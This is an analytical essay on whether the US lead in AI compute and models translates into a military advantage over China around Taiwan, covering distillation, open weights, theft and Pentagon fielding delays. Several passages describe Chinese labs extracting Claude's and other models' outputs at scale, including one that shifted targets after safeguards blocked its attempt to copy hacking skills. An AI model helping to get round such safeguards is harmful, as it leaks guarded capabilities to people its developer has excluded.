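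Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year, an equal model will take about 35,000 chips next year and 12,500 the year after. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could easily manage that. But a leader that still has 100,000 chips will be able to do next year what would take about 280,000 today, so it will have moved on to a more capable model by the time the follower matches today's.

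Whether a lead in compute protects Taiwan depends on the military task. In some tasks, improvement beyond a certain level adds little. Once Chinese software can reliably tell a warship from a ferry in a radar image, the United States gains little from a model that does it slightly better. In hacking, the two sides work directly against each other, and a newer model can keep finding flaws that the older one misses. A lead in compute can therefore stay useful for years in hacking but only for months in tasks like identifying ships. Pilz, Heim and Brown also point out that the leader sees dangerous capabilities before they spread and has time to prepare defences. This might be the more dependable benefit for the United States, since it could learn from its own models roughly what the PLA could have a few months later.

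### What else compute buys

If both countries had the same model and devoted the same share of their chips to running it, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim wondered whether China would have enough chips to serve its users at scale, even if it had enough to train a competitive model.

This shortage would probably hurt China's economy well before it hurt the PLA. In a crisis, Beijing could take over a tenth of China's computing stock, which at the end of 2025 was around 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of Horinger. That might be plenty for reading satellite images and planning supplies. The shortage would affect the PLA more in work that can use almost any number of copies of an AI model, such as searching all of an opponent's software for flaws.

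Researchers also use compute for experiments, as Feith notes. They try out many ideas on smaller models before they commit to a large training run, so a country with more chips can test more ideas and should find better algorithms. The assumption that both countries have equally good algorithms is therefore doubtful in the long run, unless the ideas leak. The advantage from having more chips would be larger if AI took over much of the research.

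Weapons design could benefit in a similar way, because engineers can have AI propose and simulate thousands of hull shapes, guidance programs or explosives. But they still have to build and test the result. If a missile takes two years to design and three to build and test, halving the design time cuts the total from five years to four.

### On a jammed drone or a ship

Very little of this computing power is available to a drone that has lost its radio link. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each, while a small quadcopter flies on a few hundred watts. The drone therefore has to carry a far weaker processor and a much smaller model, and adding chips to US data centers doesn't help it in flight.

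Data centres can still help before take-off. Engineers can use a large model to train a small one, generate practice images of ships in bad weather, or rewrite the drone's software overnight after the enemy changes its jamming. The American lead in compute would therefore produce better small models and faster updates. Chip controls have little effect on the drone's own processor, because a small drone needs much less processing power than the threshold at which the American limits begin. The H200's processing power is almost ten times that threshold, according to IFP.

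Ships have more room and electricity, so a destroyer could carry a rack of servers and keep running a good model with all its communications links cut. But China has enough chips to equip its ships this way too. Putting 72 chips on each of 400 ships, roughly the size of its battle fleet, would take 28,800 chips, about 2 percent of what Huawei will make this year.

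## How China closes the gap in models

The formula in the previous section predicts a US lead of about ten months, but tests of actual models show four or five. Chinese developers make up part of the difference by learning from American work. They read published research, recruit researchers from abroad, build on models anyone can download, and train their own models on the answers of American ones. They also reproduce American results, which is easier once someone has shown they are possible, and they could steal a finished model. The United States can do little about most of this. It could slow the copying of its models' answers, which would probably add one to three months to its lead, and it could make theft harder.

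### Published ideas and moving researchers

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the US Army Cyber Institute, coined the phrase "idea fluidity" in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He means that the algorithmic ideas behind AI cross borders quickly and freely, through papers, published models and researchers who change jobs. One large online archive received about 12,500 new AI papers in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. Western laboratories published many of the methods now in common use, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

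Dotterrer contrasts AI with the atom bomb. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine countries have built a nuclear weapon, because governments can deny others enriched uranium. Companies sell AI chips all over the world, however, and he considers the American controls on them porous and unlikely to last. He thinks competitors can now copy a military technology in months or even weeks, when it once took them years or decades.

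A paper describes the main idea but omits much of the practical knowledge, such as how to mix the training data or rescue a training run that is going wrong. Researchers take some of this knowledge with them when they change employers. Dotterrer cites figures showing that American institutions employed 59 percent of top AI researchers in 2019 and 42 percent in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. Stricter visa rules would do little to slow this transfer, because China now trains its own experts. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled American investors in January 2025, had about 200 authors. Nearly all of them had attended Chinese universities, and almost half had never studied outside China.

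### Repeating a result that is known to be possible

R1 is also the best-known case of a Chinese company quickly matching an American breakthrough. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI kept most of the training method secret and hid o1's full reasoning, but anyone could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. According to the Modern War Institute, DeepSeek combined techniques from Western research and, with far less computing power than its rivals, produced a model about as good as the best American ones.

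A follower saves time by knowing what worked. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising approaches, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Finding the right one will take five and a half months on average. If the laboratory's product then reveals that the answer is one of two approaches, a competitor needs only a month and a half on average. Keeping the method secret preserves some of the lead, but selling the product reveals that it exists. The competitor still has to pay for its own training run, which requires chips.

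### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and within months other Chinese laboratories had released competitive models that built on its innovations. When a company publishes weights, everyone gets the model's full ability at once. The company usually keeps the training data and code private, so others can run and adapt the model but can't easily build its successor.

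Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap averaged eight points on its Capabilities Index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2.

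An armed force that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own servers without an internet connection and train it further on secret data. The developer can't see how the force uses the model or cut off its access. Any military with enough chips therefore need not be more than about four months behind the best commercial models, even if Washington restricts access to them. (The PLA could presumably demand the closed Chinese models too, so open weights may matter more to smaller countries, including Taiwan.) If US forces take longer than four months to install a new model, an opponent that downloads and installs one quickly could be using the better model.

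The largest open models need a rack of servers, so they can't run on drones or most vehicles. Dotterrer estimates that frontier abilities reach consumer-grade hardware within 12 months, which is probably the more relevant delay for equipment in the field.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counts this as authorised, along with distillation from models whose licences allow it. The dispute between the United States and China is about distillation from models whose owners forbid it.

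Distillation saves much of the work of finding good training examples. To improve a model at hard programming problems, developers normally have to collect the problems, let the model attempt each one many times, check the attempts and train it on those that worked. If the model succeeds once in 100 tries, each good example takes an average of 100 attempts, whereas a teacher model that succeeds half the time needs only two. If the teacher also shows its intermediate steps, the student can learn the method as well as the answer. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, reasoning of this kind is among the most expensive abilities to develop, which makes it especially tempting to copy.

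Distillation can bring a model close to the one it learns from, but the model would need something else to overtake it. The method cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers who use it still need advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one project Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. They warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up depending on other people's breakthroughs.

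### What American companies disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly extracting abilities from its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched to extracting from it within 24 hours, so collection can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale.

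Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* gave much larger numbers. The daily averages here are its totals divided by the number of days in each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
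| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures cover only one American company's models, and not every exchange became training data. Z.ai, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training environments and investigate new model designs. This kind of help doesn't count as distillation, but it could become more valuable to Chinese laboratories as American models get better at AI research.

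In September, OpenAI similarly accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

The US government was slower to act. In April the White House promised to share information, help develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren (2026) found this response underwhelming in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By the end of June the government had imposed and then lifted export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented distillation, but only because they stopped practically everyone from using the models. The administration also left more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, off a trade blacklist to avoid further tension with Beijing.

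On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, in an advisory, of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation with Beijing's knowledge (China Economic Review, *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations*, 2026). China rejected the accusations as unfounded (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). Its commerce ministry called distillation a common practice, pointed out that some American companies distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

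### How much of the catch-up it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an obvious interest in their answer.

The companies that distilled the most do not so far have the best models, which suggests that distillation is not the main way China closes the gap. *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of personal notes, compares the laboratories in Anthropic's February disclosure. MiniMax had 81 percent of the exchanges, but its M2.5 model ranked only 74th on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and was strong mainly in a few areas such as coding. Moonshot had about a quarter as many exchanges and built a much stronger general model. In the September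 numbers, Alibaba had six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model behind the newest estimate of the gap. The comparison is crude, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can be worth more than millions of poor ones.

The abilities that Chinese models lack are better evidence of how much they learned from American ones. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. But K3 did much worse in the British and American governments' hacking tests than its general scores would suggest. A model that had learned largely from American models' answers might show this pattern, since American companies guard hacking skills more closely than most other skills. When Z.ai tried to copy those skills from Anthropic's Fable,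 the safeguards spoiled its results until it gave up.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the pattern, because it trailed American models by less in hacking than overall. Z.ai's campaign to copy hacking skills seems to have come later, when the company was preparing GLM-5.3. So Chinese developers can build some of these skills without copying guarded answers, or copy them from models with weaker safeguards.

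Kimi K3 also benefited from American hardware. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for its development. And many of the exchanges Anthropic counted between May and July probably came too late to affect Kimi K3, which was released in July.

Chinese laboratories credit their own engineering. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If so, the design would help with China's shortage of fast memory, because a smaller model takes up less of it, though it wouldn't necessarily need less computation. Developers tend to report better scores than independent testers find, so the claim needs outside confirmation. Meituan, a food-delivery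 company, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

Distillation probably accounts for one to three months of the catch-up. The compute formula predicts a US lead five or six months longer than tests show, but rented chips and good engineering also explain part of that difference, and Chinese companies may also put more of their chips into their best models. The estimate for distillation is rough, and the formula itself could be off by several months.

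### What happened after the crackdown

American companies tightened their safeguards during 2026. Anthropic improved its detection of distillation, started giving users summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, and began asking some customers to prove their identity. By November, such measures seemed to be working. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards were part of the reason. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too.

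The measured gap has not clearly widened yet. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at the same stage in November, two months after the American accusations. But Moonshot may have collected much of its training data before the safeguards improved, so the next generation of models will be a better test.

That generation could be late. Z.ai hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but new American limits on renting chips abroad may push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot normally takes six months between major releases and expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. The gap on the Progress Index will reach seven months if no Chinese model beats K3.1 Pro before the end of March, and almost ten months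 if none does before the end of June, slightly more than the nine that Ahmed mentions.

These figures are illustrative, and they rest on the unlikely assumption that no other Chinese company does better in the meantime. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, notes that dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, so one or two failures would not remove China from the frontier. Chinese developers have also found other models to distill. Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models, and The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many other companies are moving to Google's. A crackdown by two American companies may therefore set China back only by the difference between the best model to distill and the next best.

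### Stolen models

Theft would give China more than any other channel, and sooner. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Thieves could also take models that their developers have never released, while distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. China would immediately have a model equal to the best American one, though only about a seventh as much computing power to run it on. It would start to fall behind again as American developers built better models, unless the thieves also got the training code or came back for the next model.

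None of the accusations described above involves stolen weights. The closest public example is the March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Within weeks, volunteers had made versions that followed instructions better, needed less memory or could handle images. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets was the top-rated priority in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research.

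Better security would prevent the US lead, now four or five months, from falling to zero overnight, though it would not lengthen that lead. Preventing such a loss matters more for deterrence than gaining an extra month or two. Without better security, a government that plans around a one-year lead could lose it without knowing.

### What the United States could slow, and at what cost

The table gives rough judgements of how much Washington and American companies could add to the frontier lead through each channel.

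| Channel | Possible gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and moving researchers | a few weeks | slower American research, fewer foreign recruits |
| Open-weight releases | close to none | American companies give up the open market to Chinese ones |
| Distillation | one to three months | inconvenience for honest customers, possible Chinese retaliation |
| Independent discovery | a few weeks | companies keep successes secret and sell less |
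| Theft | no gain, but prevents a sudden loss | expensive security, closer vetting of staff |

Stopping American open-weight releases would achieve little because the best open models are already Chinese. Blocking distillation is the only measure of this kind that could add months to the US lead, and the full gain would require Google, Meta and others to protect their models as effectively as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even then, the lead would rise to perhaps six to eight months, well short of the 12 to 24 that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. Most of the remaining increase would have to come from chip controls.

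Dotterrer concludes that the United States can't keep its breakthroughs to itself and should concentrate on using them faster than China does. Uren doubts that Washington can stop distillation. A large grey market sells American models to Chinese professors, students and programmers, and as a by-product it generates records of their conversations that are useful for training. He expects the market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban because it is so lucrative.

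Anthropic argues for tighter controls. In a June letter to US lawmakers, it said that distillation turns hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for competitors, helps the PLA, and will give Chinese companies the hacking skills of its Mythos Preview model sooner. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot support its claim that safeguards can slow Chinese companies down.

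Dotterrer's argument is strongest for general ideas, which no safeguard can contain. But a distiller needs thousands or millions of good answers from someone else's model, and the owner can refuse to supply them. Protecting a few skills that matter in war, such as hacking, is also easier than protecting everything a model can do, and it inconveniences fewer customers. However, it requires competitors to cooperate. After Z.ai gave up on Fable, it turned to another American company's best model because it thought the safeguards there were weaker.

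## How long armed forces take to turn a model into a capability

American AI companies lead Chinese ones by four or five months. That lead helps in the Taiwan Strait only if US forces put new models to use about as quickly as the PLA does. They probably do for software such as targeting tools, but they are so slow to field autonomous drones in large numbers that the PLA could have them first, even though it would get a comparable model later.

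### From a frontier lead to a fielded lead

Start the clock on the day an American model first has some useful ability. US forces have that ability in quantity after their fielding delay, D(US). An equal Chinese model appears M months after the American one, and the PLA then needs its own fielding delay, D(China). The fielded lead is the time between the two fielding dates:

F = M + D(China) − D(US).

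Two examples with invented delays show how widely F can vary. Both use a frontier lead of seven months, Epoch AI's average since 2023. If US forces take six months to get a new model into their targeting software and the PLA takes 12, US forces have the capability in month 6 and the PLA in month 19, so F is 13 months, almost twice the frontier lead. If fielding autonomous drones in quantity takes the United States 48 months and China 30, the PLA has them in month 37 and US forces in month 48, so F is −11 months and China leads. With a frontier lead of four and a half months, closer to today's, F is 10.5 months in the first example and −13.5 in the second.

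Fielding a model a month faster therefore helps as much as an extra month of frontier lead. If both countries took exactly four years, the United States would still field everything four and a half months earlier. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, slightly overstates the effect of long delays when it calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" to a military because armed forces need years to absorb AI. But over four years, a small difference in speed is enough to cancel the lead. If US forces took 10 percent longer than the PLA, they would lose 4.8 months, slightly more than they started with.

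### Putting a new model into old software

The Pentagon has been developing Maven, its targeting system, since 2017. As described earlier, computer vision and then Claude raised the number of targets it could process each day more than fiftyfold. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) conclude from the Iran campaign that AI is now central to American warfighting. It took years to build Maven and get commanders to rely on it. Adding Claude was probably much faster, since the data feeds and users were already there.

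The best evidence of how quickly armed forces can replace a model comes from the Pentagon's removal of Claude. Around the end of February 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to stop using its products, after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other companies' models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If he meant at least two months, replacing the model in Maven took no more than about four and a half months. Michael had good reason to make the change sound easy, but even the whole classified migration looked likely to take only about seven months.

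The dispute also affects M, because the frontier lead available to US forces is that of the best American model they are allowed to use. In October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, any lead the Pentagon still had on that index depended on Google and xAI. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's ban in August, but a second case was still open in September.

The Pentagon's own target, set in Hegseth's January memo, is much shorter at 30 days. The department's AI office is supposed to meet it by arranging regular deliveries with vendors, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that the managers of the seven lead projects must show progress every month, starting in July. Michael has admitted that the department has historically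 not used AI to its full potential, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If US forces met the 30-day target for targeting software, D(US) would fall to about one month.

The Pentagon took far longer than 30 days to add ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, a portal that gives more than three million military staff and contractors access to commercial models. It announced the portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and said that the other two would soon follow. In June, OpenAI still expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Both models reached the portal on 31 August, nearly nine months after the announcement, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Tucker (2026),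 in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions months of security testing just for unclassified work. This isn't a strict test of the 30-day order, because connecting a new vendor presumably takes longer than updating an existing one. There seems to be no public count of how often the Pentagon meets the target.

Armed forces can also have access to a model and get little out of it. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July, more than half of the people it is meant for (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). But one official told Vincent that a job that takes 20 minutes at home with Claude takes four hours on government systems, where the official can't build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is only one person's experience, but if it is typical, a US officer with a chatbot may be further behind an American office worker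 than China is behind the United States.

Building and deploying new software takes longer than putting a new model into existing software. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, describe a programme to link US command centres around the world so that they can act on shared data. The programme took 18 months to produce a first usable version and another six to deploy it globally. They present this as a success, and Plumb used to run the office that led the programme, so two years is probably closer to the Pentagon's best than to its average.

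### Why weapons take years

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes for its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) and put the average time to deliver a capability at over 12 years. GAO expects the average to rise because several programmes have postponed important steps without moving their delivery dates. In a June report, GAO specified that the 12 years lead only to an initial capability, so fielding in quantity takes longer. The Pentagon also has a faster route, which is supposed to take five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, and some are ending without anything that forces can use.

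Expensive aircraft and missiles are a poor guide to how long a cheap drone takes. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, studied drones specifically and found eight kinds of barrier: technical, cultural, bureaucratic, political and industrial ones, plus testing, integration and human oversight. (His warning about the general pace of change is that the Army needed 12 years to replace its fitness test.)

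Small drones still need pilots. Ukrainian companies sell AI guidance modules for about $300, and AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But full autonomy requires data that hardly anyone has collected. Waymo's latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, but the US Navy keeps only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produce. A company that builds uncrewed ships told Steckler that such ships are still worse than people at spotting whales. Better language models won't supply the missing data. OpenAI's Pentagon contract also provides its models only through the cloud, so troops can't build them into a drone, according to The Cipher Brief.

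Steckler takes his example of cultural resistance from his own branch. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander says mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95. The Army later made the idea a permanent programme, but it chose an ageing drone, the Shadow, and treated it as a way to extend what helicopter pilots could see. Shadows took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Units began leaving them behind on deployments, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025. An armed force can evidently be too slow both to adopt a technology and to drop the wrong version of it.

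Politics can hold up funding or lead a supplier to withdraw. Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, an old surveillance drone, to pay for a better one. After thousands of its employees protested, Google said in 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract. Maven continued, as it did later after losing Claude, so a dispute with one company seems to delay a program by months rather than years.

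Testing took up most of the time in one of Steckler's cases. The Navy ordered an uncrewed helicopter, the Fire Scout, in 2012 after an urgent request from the field, and it flew a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and in 2024 decided to get rid of it. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its central testing office by nearly 74 percent. The cut could speed up approvals, but commanders may then refuse to use equipment they don't trust. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

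The captain's decision also shows poor integration, because the ship had the update before anyone had written the doctrine or trained the crew for it. Training takes time even for simple equipment. Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective with a small attack drone, while the US Army's new course lasts three weeks. Human oversight, the last of the eight barriers, slows operations more than it slows fielding. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Software that finds a ship in seconds saves little time if the crew waits that long for permission.

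### Replicator and its successor

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a program to counter China's larger forces by fielding thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which had struggled against jamming in Ukraine and cost about $100,000 each, while many Ukrainian drones cost less than $1,000.

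Officials who worked on Replicator judge it more favourably. They told MeriTalk that they had also put thousands more drones on contract. The programme's former director said it had been on track to meet its goal when he left, according to *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025). But drones on contract can't be used until they are delivered, and the shortfall wasn't only in numbers. Responsible Statecraft, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some of the chosen systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones, the part of the programme that a lead in AI should have helped with most.

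Officials told Steckler that bureaucracy was partly to blame for the failure. Replicator had no budget line of its own and depended on money and contracts from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition.

In late 2025, the Pentagon moved the whole programme to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025). The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon wants about $54 billion for the following year, roughly 240 times as much (Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026)). At a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator said the group would lead on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate programme, Drone Dominance, handled small ones. The larger drones matter more for Taiwan because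 a small quadcopter can't fly far enough to reach most of the strait. In its written statement to the committee, the group defined its mission as bringing together what commanders need, new technology and factory capacity. The new budget would solve one of Replicator's problems, but it is too early to tell whether the group can spend so much money well.

US forces can field a simple drone quickly. SpektreWorks, a company that may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone it had copied from Iran's Shahed. US forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later. LUCAS needed no breakthrough in autonomy, and it isn't clear how many SpektreWorks can build.

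### Drones made from Chinese parts

China can influence how quickly the US gets American drones, because their manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earths. Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the US commercial market and over 80 percent of the world market. Many models on the Pentagon's list of approved drones still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. One manufacturer said building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American rules restrict Chinese parts in weapons.

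Labour also adds to the cost of making drones in America. A Ukrainian drone maker pays its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. A Ukrainian producer working with a British partner won the Pentagon's first Drone Dominance competition, scoring 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Allies can clearly help, but Ukraine still relies on Chinese parts too.

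The AI boom that produces the American lead in models also makes it harder to turn those models into military capability. Builders of uncrewed ships compete for Caterpillar engines with data centres, which use the same engines as generators.

China also depends to some extent on the United States and its allies, which dominate the market for the advanced chips that let a drone steer itself. But Russia gets Nvidia's Jetson processors through grey-market sellers despite sanctions, and the PLA could presumably do the same. Beijing could stop exports of batteries and magnets much more easily than Washington could stop the smuggling of pocket-sized processors.

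### How fast the PLA adopts AI

Several analysts think China adopts military AI faster than the United States does. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed thousands of PLA procurement documents. Many of the projects had short development times, which allow "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation", according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Subsidies and tax breaks encourage Chinese companies to adapt civilian products for the PLA. The procurement documents are good evidence that the PLA tries many things quickly, but they don't show whether units ended up using the products.

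Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that China combines advanced technology with quick decisions and a tolerance for risk, while Western defence programmes typically take five to 10 years from concept to deployment. He points to an exercise off Zhuhai in March 2026, in which uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted targets as a group. But he acknowledges that he inferred his model of Chinese adoption from outward signs, because the institutions are opaque. His comparison also favours China, because it sets typical Western programmes against China's public demonstrations.

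The most detailed evidence on the PLA's difficulties comes from its own writers. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), a RAND study, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals published between January 2024 and July 2025. The main aim for AI in these articles is to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The articles also discuss combining data from ships, aircraft and satellites, and directing swarms of drones. A second aim is better logistics, and army, navy and air force units already report using AI to run warehouses.

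PLA researchers complain that they lack real-world data, particularly on underwater operations and complex air combat. They propose to collect more in exercises, simulate what they can't collect, and design algorithms that need less. US forces also struggle with messy and unlabelled data, but they have used Maven in a war, and the PLA cannot easily get similar experience.

Writers in the PLA's journals also worry about officers' abilities. The PLA has long used the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. AI could help such officers, as these writers hope, but an officer who can't judge a situation may also be unable to tell when the software has got it wrong. The proposed remedies, such as standard courses and temporary postings to civilian AI projects, would take years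 to reach the whole officer corps.

Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster decisions and cooperating swarms, with no concrete applications or published results. This is limited evidence that the PLA has no such applications, since it would keep its best systems secret and the review stops in mid-2025. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at a PLA university had tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. It would still take time to get from such a test to a unit that can do the same at sea under jamming.

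Public evidence that the PLA uses large language models is also limited. The PLA is using DeepSeek in its effort to modernise military healthcare, according to a Foundation for Defense of Democracies analysis cited by The Cipher Brief. Hospitals are a sensible place to start, as travel forms on GenAI.mil are for the Pentagon, but neither use shows how soon a model will help to find ships.

China probably runs cheap experiments faster than the United States and can certainly manufacture drones faster. No good public evidence shows that it gets complicated AI software into widespread use faster.

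### What the known delays imply

Nobody outside China seems to have published a figure in months for the PLA's fielding delay, so D(China) remains a guess. As an illustration, the table shows how short that delay would have to be to cancel the American lead in the American cases above. F is zero when D(China) equals D(US) minus M, and the table sets M at 4.5 months.

| American case | Months taken | PLA delay at which F is zero |
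|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model in Maven | 4.5 or less | 0 |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | nearly 9 | about 4 |
| LUCAS attack drone | under 12 | under 8 |
| Software for command centres | 24 | about 20 |
| Thousands of drones through Replicator | over 24 | over 20 |
| A weapon on the five-year route | 60 (planned) | about 56 |
| Average major weapon | over 144 | over 140 |

The times are measured from different events, such as an order, an announcement or a contract, so the rows are only roughly comparable. For a system like Maven, the PLA would have to install new models instantly just to catch up. For thousands of drones, it would catch up if it fielded them in less than about 20 months, and it could take longer if the American effort keeps falling behind schedule.

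Suppose the PLA needs six to 18 months to put a new model into its targeting software, and US forces need four and a half to nine. The US fielded lead is then between about two and 18 months. For autonomous drones in quantity, suppose China needs 24 to 48 months and the United States 36 to 60. The United States could then be anywhere from 32 months behind to 17 months ahead. These assumed ranges suggest that the invented figure of 13 months for software was reasonable, if a little optimistic. For drones, it is uncertain which side would lead, although China's factories make a Chinese lead more likely.

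### What a war would speed up

A major war would shorten many of these delays. Steckler expects political obstacles to be among the first to fall, followed by bureaucratic ones. Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, the US government set up a board with sweeping powers over industry. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system and now takes as little as two weeks. It can move this quickly because the drones are cheap and soldiers stop using the ones that fail. Resistance among officers would also fade, as it did in Ukraine, where senior leaders at first dismissed small attack drones as primitive.

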